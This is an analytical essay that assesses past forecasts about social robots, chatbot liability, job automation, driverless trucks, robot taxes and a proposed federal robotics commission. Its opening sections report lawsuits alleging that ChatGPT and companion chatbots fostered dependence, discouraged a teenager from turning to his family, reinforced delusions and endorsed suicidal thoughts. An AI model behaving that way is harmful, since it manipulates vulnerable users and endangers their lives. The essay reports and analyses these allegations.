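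### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, that it became his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. If both numbers are correct, an important question is whether urging him to seek help was enough once the company's software had detected the danger.

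More families sued that autumn. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge approved a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, brought a separate suit in federal court, where an attempt to pause the case failed, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

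Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas sued as well, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness.

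The European Parliament's list of vulnerable groups only partly matches the people in these cases. The petition to coordinate the suits describes the deaths of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). A disabled man with bipolar disorder sued in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). Old people, the main concern in the debate over care robots, hardly appear among the users in the best-known suits.

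Nobody knows how often chatbots cause such harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Many people in distress would have talked to somebody or something else anyway, so the figure indicates how many people could get a bad answer but reveals little about how many are harmed by one.

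Studies of users are also inconclusive. In a four-week experiment with 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These are volunteers' accounts of their own experience, but they are a reason to doubt that companion chatbots only do harm.

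### Why courts became less lenient towards software

In 2015 Calo predicted that the law's leniency towards software "will plausibly unwind in the coming decades". He reasoned that judges and Congress had been able to protect software companies because only information was at stake. They had done so through the economic loss doctrine and Section 230, the 1996 law that gives websites immunity over users' posts. He expected robots to end this leniency because they can injure people, and a company could hardly use free speech as a defence when its robot physically hurts someone.

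A chatbot should have stayed on the protected side of that line, because under Calo's definition a machine that merely provides information does not act on the world and so is not a robot. Calo also described the legal obstacle that Garcia faced ten years later. Readers of an encyclopedia that was wrong about poisonous mushrooms could not sue its publisher successfully under product liability law, because the book's contents were not a product.

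Conway got around that obstacle by relying on cases about apps. In 2022 a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where the app had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone. In 2023 a federal judge in California had used similar reasoning to let families sue social media companies over features said to encourage compulsive use. The Lyft case fits Calo's theory fairly well because it involved software and a moving car. The social media case, which does not fit the theory, is closer to *Garcia* because the plaintiffs in both complained that a company had designed its software to keep people attached to it.

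Calo listed three distinctive qualities of robots: embodiment, unpredictable behaviour and social valence. He expected embodiment to end the leniency, but the leniency is weakening mainly because of the social valence of chatbots, which have no bodies. He was still right that bodily harm makes a difference. It is hard to imagine *Garcia* going as far if Sewell had lost only money. Section 230 also fits chatbots badly, because the company's own model writes the words.

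The law professor Eric Goldman calls Conway's distinction between design and content "completely nonsensical". His blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* argues that an app's design is itself expression, and that nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it says. Suppose the parents of a 13-year-old complain that a companion app never checked her age, that its characters insisted they were human, and that one of them told her that her friends did not care about her. The first complaint is about design and the third is about content. The second could be either, because the company may have programmed the behaviour but the harm comes from the words. Goldman's objection is strong for complaints like the second, which are probably the ones that matter most in attachment cases.

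His argument about age checks is weaker. He wrote that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment rules out compulsory age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling removes the categorical rule he relied on, though it does not settle the question for chatbots.

The extent of the change is easy to exaggerate. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says *Garcia* indicates a "possible shift", which is about right for one trial judge's preliminary ruling in a case that then settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) goes further, treating the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending design-based reasoning to AI systems. No jury was publicly known to have decided a chatbot injury case by early December 2026.

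Older protections also still keep companies fairly safe from lawsuits when the harmful material comes from somebody else, or when the plaintiff is an institution rather than the injured child. In September 2026 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred a suit against Google over scam apps in its store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. In November a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts over social media and children's mental health, Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports.

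### Laws for companion chatbots

Legislators moved faster on chatbots than they had on social robots. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that seven American states considered chatbot bills in their 2025 sessions, and it credits the suits against Character.AI with changing the debate. The group supported those suits, but the timing makes its claim plausible.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over several conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures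 to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar but narrower law since November 2025, which its attorney general enforces.

California's definition applies whether or not the chatbot has a body, so it would probably also cover a talking companion robot. It also avoids the problem with Conway's distinction, because a family can sue over a missing reminder without proving that the app is a product.

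The nearest equivalent to paragraph 3 is in the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This covers all three of the Parliament's groups and adds poor people, but it is much narrower than "special attention" because a chatbot can foster a strong attachment without distorting anyone's behaviour in a way the Act prohibits.

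### Scoring the concern, the machine and the law

Ethicists correctly predicted that people would bond with machines. This was only moderately difficult to predict, since people had already become attached to ELIZA in the 1960s, but the ethicists took the possibility seriously when many engineers did not. The prediction that these bonds would harm people was partly right. There are many detailed allegations of harm, and some companies have paid to settle them, but no court has yet found that an attachment caused a death.

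The ethicists did worse at predicting which machines would matter. The Sharkeys' forecasts about care are rated "condition not met" because robots never took over much of the care of children or old people. The Campaign Against Sex Robots' forecast gets the same rating because too few people own such robots for anyone to measure an effect on society. Calo's claim that robots have more social valence than perhaps any other technology was defensible in 2015, but chatbots have since overtaken robots in practice. He mentioned *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system, only in a footnote.

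The predictions about legal responses were the least accurate. No country or American state is known to have adopted the legal protection for social robots that Darling proposed, and recent laws instead protect people from the machines. The general ban on sex robots that some campaigners wanted was not adopted either. A narrower American bill against childlike sex dolls and robots passed the House of Representatives in 2018 but not the Senate. The AI Act adopted part of the European Parliament's recommendation.

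It is too early to judge Calo's forecast that leniency towards software would decline, because he allowed "decades" for it. Early signs support the forecast but not his explanation for it. His new legal category between person and object has not appeared either. Conway said in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person, and put it in the same category as a water heater for part of the case.

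## Jobs, driverless trucks and robot taxes

Chatbots also upset the forecasts about jobs. In the early 2010s, writers on automation mostly expected machines to take over driving, factory work and clerical work first and creative work last. The estimate that shaped the debate came from two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. Their paper *The Future of Employment* (2013) put about 47% of American employment at high risk of "computerisation", meaning any takeover of a job by computer-controlled equipment, which covers both robots and software.

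### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, a database that describes what people in each American occupation do, and matched it to employment figures for 2010. This gave them 702 occupations with about 138 million jobs.

Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and waiters got a 0.

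To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed measurable traits that might make a job hard to automate. They chose three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They used nine O\*NET scores as proxies for these, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.

The last ingredient was a **Gaussian process classifier**, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples and estimates the probability that an unlabelled one would get a 1. It assumes that occupations with similar scores tend to have similar labels, but it does not assume a straight-line relationship. For each occupation it estimates a hidden number *f*, roughly "automatability", and converts it into a probability:

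P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

If *f* is 0, the probability is 50%. If *f* is 1.32, it is 79%, the figure for drivers of heavy trucks. (The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about *f*.)

Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as noisy measurements, so their classifier's estimates could contradict those labels. They had labelled waiters as not automatable, but waiters' O\*NET scores resembled those of jobs labelled automatable, so the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of being automatable. It gave surveyors, whom they had labelled automatable, a probability of 38%.

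As a check, they trained the classifier on half of the 70 occupations and compared its output with the labels of the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. An occupation labelled 1 got a higher probability than one labelled 0 about 89% of the time. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the test couldn't show whether they were correct, because it compared a classifier trained on the group's opinions with other opinions from the same group.

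Finally, they counted every occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk. These occupations had 47% of the jobs, or about 65 million. The choice of 0.7 matters a great deal, and nothing in the method makes it better than other cut-offs. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique by two Melbourne economists, repeated the calculation with slightly different employment figures and got 48% with the same cut-off, 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with one of 0.9.

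### What the headlines made of it

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take. Their figure left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and any new work that automation might create.

Later accounts left most of this out. *Oops*, a check by the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the figure a prediction that technology would probably eliminate 47% of American jobs within 20 years. Even the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the American government's source of employment figures, published a study by Michael Handel that treats the figure as a forecast of a 47% decline in total jobs.

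Frey and Osborne deserve some of the blame if readers came away expecting millions of lost jobs. In the same passage as the "decade or two", they invited readers to treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, and wrote that computers would probably replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon". In their introduction, they said they would argue that truck driving and legal writing "will soon be automated", while persuading would not.

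Handel calculates how fast occupations would have to shrink for the headline version to be right. An occupation that loses 25% of its jobs in each of two decades ends up 44% smaller. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of American occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank that fast. Total employment grew from 130.6 million employees in 2009 to 155.5 million in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026).

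### Nine percent or forty-seven?

The best-known objection is that machines take over tasks but seldom whole occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made it in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), pointing out that even high-risk occupations contain many tasks that are hard to automate. They used an international survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then calculated a risk for each worker. A bookkeeper who spends half her time talking to clients would get a lower risk than one who only enters figures. They estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both on average across 21 countries and in the United States.

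Coelli and Borland, who also criticize the 47% estimate, doubt the common view that the 9% estimate corrected a mistake. They think most of the difference comes from the survey behind the 9%, which sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose one group contains two equally large occupations, with risks of 95% and 5%. Frey and Osborne would count half of the workers as high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, every worker gets a risk near 50% and none reaches the cut-off. This grouping, which has little to do with tasks, probably makes the task-based estimate too low.

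Coelli and Borland themselves object to the hand labels. O\*NET's list of accountants' tasks includes interviewing workers, supervising audits and designing accounting systems, yet the Oxford group decided that machines could do all of it. American employers had about 1.45 million accountants and auditors in May 2025, up from roughly 1.2 million in 2013. Frey and Osborne's probabilities also contradict the theory behind them. If handling irregular objects is hard for machines, jobs that need more dexterity should have lower probabilities of automation, but on average they have higher ones.

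### Did the high-risk jobs grow more slowly?

Even if 47% is an arbitrary number, the ranking of occupations might still be useful. Coelli and Borland tested this on 701 occupations, using the percentage change in American employment from 2013 to 2018 and giving larger occupations more weight.

On their own, the probabilities had some predictive power. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0. The high-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7%.

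Coelli and Borland then added a measure that labour economists had used since 2003. It sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly mental or manual. As an alternative to this measure, they used an index of how much routine work a job involves.

| What the comparison includes | Growth at probability 1 compared with 0 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability alone | −6.6 points | 0.006 |
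| Probability and the routine/manual categories | −2.7 points | 0.345 |
| Probability and the index of routine work | −1.6 points | 0.704 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real relationship. Once the comparison includes either older measure, the probabilities add nothing distinguishable from chance. Routine mental work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1%, while the other categories grew by 11% to 12%. Someone who knew nothing about machine learning could have done just as well by predicting that routine office work would fare poorly.

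This result is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne. They rated 81% of routine mental employment as high risk, so the two measures overlap heavily and are hard to separate with five years of data. Their paper was also about technology that had barely reached most workplaces by 2018.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It tests the organisation's own estimate that 14% of jobs were at high risk, not the 47% estimate. On average, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half, with all occupations weighted equally regardless of size. Food preparation assistants were one exception, with the highest risk of any group, at 50%, but some of the fastest growth. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, perhaps because automation also raised productivity and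 lowered prices.

According to the OECD brief, 74% of workers with little education were in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation in 2012, compared with 13% of the highly educated. The employment rate of the less educated did not fall relative to other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population fell by four percentage points.

ITIF found a correlation of only 0.26 between automation risk and the change in American jobs after 2013. Squaring the correlation, as is usual, risk would account for about 7% of the differences in job change between occupations. Its main examples are insurance underwriters, whose employment grew by 16.4% by the end of 2021 despite a 99% probability of automation, and recreational therapists, the safest occupation on the list, whose employment fell by 8.9%.

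Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had named as threatened. Together they grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than all jobs, which grew by 6.6%. Those threatened mainly by robots and AI grew by 13.9%, and those already affected by older computer technology grew by 2.7%. He found no general acceleration of job loss. But his data end before language models arrived, and his view of the years to 2029 relies on BLS projections, some earlier ones of which were badly wrong. For example, the BLS had projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 3% between 2008 and 2018, but it fell by 41%.

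### Telemarketers, truckers and carers

A few occupations explain the averages. The employment figures are from Handel, and the probabilities are from Frey and Osborne.

| Occupation | Probability | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 341,600 | 167,700 | −51% |
| Cashiers | 97% | 3,550,000 | 3,648,500 | +3% |
| Forklift and similar operators | 93% | 610,300 | 615,000 | +1% |
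| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | 1,798,400 | 1,958,800 | +9% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 426,700 | 250,300 | −41% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 50,900 | 76,100 | +49% |

Frey and Osborne ranked telemarketers as the most automatable occupation. The number of telemarketers did fall, to 136,900 by 2019, but probably not mainly because of automation. It had already dropped by more than a third between 1999 and 2009, before Frey and Osborne wrote, and BLS researchers attribute most of the later decline to "do not call" registers and caller ID. The number of programmers has also fallen, which the BLS attributes mostly to offshoring.

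The number of truck drivers grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* puts it at about 2.2 million in 2022 and projects 4% growth over the following decade. Monthly figures for the trucking industry, which include office staff and mechanics but exclude drivers at other kinds of company, show no sudden fall since. The industry employed about 1.47 million people in October 2026, almost the same as in July, according to the bureau's preliminary figures.

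The most striking miss was the 74% probability of automation for personal care aides, who help old and disabled people at home. Their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. Statisticians now count them together with home health aides, and the combined occupation is the largest in the United States, with 4.3 million employees in May 2025. Frey and Osborne had written that commercial robots could already do more complex tasks in elderly care. Robots that could wash or lift people did not become available, while the number of old people kept growing.

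Handel also looked at radiologists, because in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had been pessimistic about their prospects over the next five to ten years. The number of American radiologists who mainly treated patients rose from 36,493 that year to 37,068 in 2019. Ten years after Hinton's forecast, hospitals were complaining of a shortage of radiologists.

### Language models reverse the ranking

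Frey and Osborne rated writers (3.8% likely to be automated), application developers (4.2%) and mathematicians (4.7%) among the safest workers. They argued that social intelligence was hard for machines, noting that no chat program had yet convinced the judges of an annual contest that it was human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a similar test at the University of California, San Diego. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

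Within months of ChatGPT's release, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock estimated in "GPTs are GPTs" (2023) that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% had at least half. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Writers, mathematicians and interpreters were among the most exposed. Dishwashers and short-order cooks, whose jobs Frey and Osborne had rated 77% and 94% likely to be automatable, had no exposed tasks.

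The relationship with pay also reversed. In 2013, low-paid jobs seemed most at risk of automation, but exposure to language models is generally higher in well-paid ones. "Exposed" is weaker than "automatable", though, since a translator who works twice as fast with a language model may lose her job, earn more or translate more.

Frey and Osborne's written predictions were sometimes more accurate than their numerical estimates. In 2013 they suggested that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", and that algorithms might eventually learn to write programs from large databases of code. This is a fair description of what happened. But they put the probability of automation for application developers at only 4.2%, because the work scored high on traits such as originality.

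Their forecast about trucks, legal writing and persuasion was wrong, as machines could persuade people before they could replace many truck drivers. Lawyers now use language models to draft documents, though some have had to apologise to judges for invented citations. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, when given basic personal information about its opponent, was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner.

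Frey and Osborne reconsidered their estimate on its tenth anniversary and mostly stood by it. The Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets, say Oxford experts* predicted that companies would use generative AI for lower-stakes work such as customer service. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs". In a comment published by the University of Oxford, Frey and Osborne expected many jobs to be automated, but not because of generative AI. They thought the bottlenecks to automation they had identified in 2013 would remain without major breakthroughs.

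Frey and Osborne's point about messy surroundings has held up, as the slow progress of household robots shows, but their view of creativity has not. Their 2013 paper gave "developing new principles" in mathematics as an example of work that needed human creativity, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The forecast excluded major breakthroughs, and Frey and Osborne could argue that these advances qualify. But a forecast that holds only if there are no major breakthroughs does not help anyone decide what to study.

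### The dispute over young workers

Beginners in occupations exposed to AI are a sensible place to look for large-scale job losses from language models, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. For example, if a firm's young staff in the least exposed jobs grew from 100 to 105, those in the most exposed jobs would have shrunk from 100 to about 91. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks outright rather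 than as an assistant.

Other studies found little or no effect. In October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it had in the early years of the internet. Some of the change had started before the release. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Many workers used chatbots, but the average effect on their earnings and hours was close to zero.

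These findings conflict less than they seem to. If three million young Americans work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% fall would mean 390,000 fewer jobs, or about 0.25% of all US employment, which would hardly show in a study of the whole workforce. The Danish study looked mainly at people who already had jobs, so it would miss graduates who were never hired.

The harder dispute is about causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Vacancies for programmers had begun to fall months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result holds when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. That makes interest rates and overhiring less convincing as a full explanation, but other differences between exposed and unexposed work could still contribute.

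In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. The second finding is more telling because Anthropic sells the technology. On this evidence, AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start certain careers, though nobody has shown how many.

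The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects gradual change. It projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 3.9%, or 762,000, between 2024 and 2034, and sales jobs by 2.0%. Its record of forecasting jobs for programmers and telemarketers suggests that these projections could be well off.

As an estimate of what machines could do, the 47% is rated "not yet due", because two decades from 2013 end in 2033. Even then, employment figures alone will not settle it, since a job can be automatable and still exist. The headline version, that 47% of jobs would vanish, has the same deadline, but employment has grown so far. If AI did destroy jobs on that scale by 2033, many of them would be jobs that Frey and Osborne had listed as safe. Their ranking of jobs by risk is rated "partly held" for the 2010s, when high-risk jobs grew more slowly than others. The forecast that truck driving would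 "soon" be automated failed.

### Four million truck drivers by 2030

The boldest forecast about truck drivers came from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, which worked with truck makers, hauliers and a transport workers' union. Its May 2017 report, *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport*, estimated that without driverless trucks, Europe and the United States would need 6.4 million truck drivers in 2030. By its estimate, between 3.4 and 4.4 million of those jobs would be redundant if companies adopted driverless trucks quickly. More than two million people could lose their jobs even if the expected cuts discouraged others from becoming drivers.

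The forecast was conditional, and the Forum presented it as one scenario among several, but press reports usually led with the 4.4 million figure. The Forum also recommended that governments consider temporary permits for driverless trucks, to control how fast the trucks spread and help displaced drivers.

In May 2025 Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began the first regular driverless deliveries on an American public highway, running trucks between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, at the truck manufacturer's request, it put a person back in the driver's seat to observe but not drive. Aurora planned to have a fleet of hundreds of trucks by the end of 2026. Waymo shelved its driverless trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

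Driverless trucking is far from halving the number of American heavy truck drivers, which would mean replacing about 1.1 million people. If each driverless truck did the work of three drivers, because it can run day and night, companies would need roughly 370,000 of them. That is more than the total number of heavy trucks, of every kind, that North American factories build in a typical year.

A loaded truck needs far more distance to stop than a car does, so its sensors have to recognise hazards much further ahead. This made highways harder to automate than their lack of pedestrians and few junctions had suggested. American rules also require the driver of a broken-down truck to put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody in it can't do. Regulators refused to let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead, and Aurora sued before they relented in October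 2025.

Some estimates also exaggerated the number of jobs that driverless trucks could replace. Handel notes that writers sometimes cited three million American truck drivers, a figure that includes people who both deliver and sell goods. In the figures he used, only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers and other vehicles that rarely make long highway trips.

The verdict on the scenario is "not yet due" because 2030 is still ahead. It will change to "condition not met" unless the number of driverless trucks grows about a thousandfold in four years. The permits look premature in hindsight, and no country is known to have adopted them for this purpose. California came closest to protecting drivers by law, but its governor vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human in every heavy driverless truck.

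### Taxing robots

Taxes on wages fund a large share of public spending, so a government that expects machines to replace workers has reason to worry about lost revenue. Mady Delvaux's 2016 draft for the European Parliament suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for taxes and social security contributions. The Parliament rejected the idea in February 2017, and the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, welcomed the decision.

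The next day, the news site Quartz published an interview in which Bill Gates argued for something similar. Gates said that if a human does $50,000 worth of work in a factory, the state taxes that income, so it should charge a similar level of tax on a robot that does the same work. He wanted to spend the money on jobs that need people, such as caring for the elderly and teaching children. He also thought it might be good if the tax slowed automation.

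The effect of a robot on tax revenue depends on how much profit it adds and whether the worker it replaces finds another job. An American worker on $50,000 and her employer together pay $7,650 in social security and Medicare contributions. Suppose she also pays $4,000 in income tax. If a robot replaces her and she never works again, the government loses $11,650 a year. But if the robot raises the company's profit by $20,000, the government recovers $4,200 through corporation tax at 21%. If she also finds another job at the same pay, it collects more than before. A tax that treats every robot as a lost worker would charge the company the same in both cases.

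Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, raised another objection in the *Financial Times* that March, asking why a tax should single out robots when airline check-in kiosks and word-processing software also save labour. A legislature would have to define which machines count, and a manufacturer could then design its machine to fall just outside the definition. Language models make this problem worse, because a tax on machines with bodies would apply to a warehouse robot but not to a program that does the work of a hundred translators.

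Economists have made better arguments for a robot tax than Gates did, but mostly for a small or temporary one. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in "Should Robots Be Taxed?" that a tax makes sense while people who trained for routine jobs are still working, and should end once they retire, because younger people can choose other careers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. On those figures, the government was in effect subsidising automation, and it could correct this by taxing labour less, without having to define a robot.

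In August 2017, South Korea's government reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax. The cut was up to two percentage points, and a two-point cut costs a company $200,000 on an investment of $10 million. The name was wrong because the government had made a subsidy less generous, and companies still got a tax break if any of the original rate was left.

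The idea of a robot tax returned when the worry shifted from robots to software. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model would go to the government. In October 2025 Bernie Sanders and his staff on a US Senate committee proposed a robot tax on large companies. OpenAI included taxes related to automated labour among the ideas in a policy paper in April 2026. Frey and Osborne have suggested taxing data instead, to encourage companies to build AI that needs less of it. This would tax one way of building AI and would not replace lost wages.

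The robot tax is a recommendation, and its verdict is "not adopted". No country is known to tax robots as such. The newer proposals avoid having to define a robot, since AI companies already record their revenue. But a tax on the sale of AI services would miss a business that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, because that business buys no tokens from anyone.

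## Whether robots would need their own law and regulator

A robot tax, statute or agency would need a legal definition of a robot. In the 2010s, American law professors argued about whether such a definition was worth writing. Ryan Calo thought robots differed enough from earlier machines to change the law as a whole. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, disagreed with him about what made robots different.

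### The law of the horse

Lawyers had already argued about whether the internet needed its own law. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". People sell horses, treat them when they are ill and get kicked by them, but he argued that ordinary contract and tort law covers all of that. A course on horse cases would miss the principles behind them. At the other extreme, some early internet lawyers thought cyberspace was a separate realm that no existing state could govern.

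In 1999, Lawrence Lessig took a middle position. He thought the internet deserved separate study because it showed how software can regulate people. For example, a government can make sharing a song illegal, or the song's owner can sell it in a format that is almost impossible to copy.

Internet law developed between these two extremes. The United States never set up an internet agency, but Congress passed special laws such as Section 230, and courts had to rethink some old rules. For example, one federal court had to decide whether a Pennsylvania company could sue a Californian one in Pennsylvania just because people there could visit the Californian company's website. It held that this was enough if the website was interactive, but not if it was passive.

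In his 2015 article on the lessons of internet law, Calo also took a middle position. He called a technology "exceptional" if its spread requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions to preserve, or deliberately replace, an existing balance of values. A few new statutes would not be enough, since dozens of states already had laws about robots of some kind. Railways qualified because they helped make negligence the usual basis of liability for accidents, and radio did because it led Congress to create the Federal Radio Commission in 1927.

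Calo forecast that robotics would pass this test and change law, institutions and legal scholarship. He based this on embodiment, social valence and emergence, his word for useful behaviour that nobody can predict. Emergence is hard to remove because its benefit and its danger have the same source. Amazon bought the warehouse robot company Kiva Systems because its system organised a warehouse in ways no human would have.

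One of his examples shows how emergence could undermine an old legal rule. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, she does not have to prove carelessness, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone was careless. But she must show that the warehouse owner had exclusive control of the barrel. If several companies' robots help to diagnose and treat an unconscious patient, perhaps nobody has exclusive control, and the patient, who most needs the rule, cannot use it.

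### A commission without powers

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo 2014), a paper for Brookings, had already proposed a new institution. Calo's main example was Toyota, whose drivers had complained that their cars accelerated on their own. Congress told the transport department to look for electronic causes. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, lacked the expertise and asked NASA for help. NASA's engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo argued that the government could not keep borrowing engineers from NASA and needed expertise of its own.

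The example supports his argument less clearly than he suggested. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash, after an expert who had studied the car's source code testified that the throttle software was defective. The plaintiffs' lawyers had found the expertise they needed without a federal commission, although the verdict does not prove NASA wrong.

The commission would have started with a handful of engineers and lawyers. They would have funded basic research, advised other agencies and legislators, brought companies and academics together, and filed briefs in difficult court cases. In a shorter piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Calo wrote that it would be premature for the commission to make rules.

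Such advisers might have caught the mistake in Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the country's first. The law defined driverless cars so broadly that it would have covered ordinary cars with automatic braking, and the state had to replace the definition.

Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* argued from the history of other agencies that the commission would probably not remain an adviser. Calo had partly conceded this, since he wanted the "kernel of an agency" that could later regulate robots if they became as important as cars or broadcasting.

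The novelist Cory Doctorow raised a more basic objection, that he could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots and not be useful for computers too. Calo replied that robots can injure people, while the law had shielded software companies from claims over lost data. His own plan weakens this answer, because the commission would also have advised on programs that trade shares and radios that choose their own frequency, neither of which is likely to cause physical injury.

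The paper also predicted that without a commission, American policy on robots would stay piecemeal, perhaps indefinitely, with "increasingly poor outcomes", and that countries that invested more in robotics and in suitable law would overtake the United States in innovation.

### Balkin's reply

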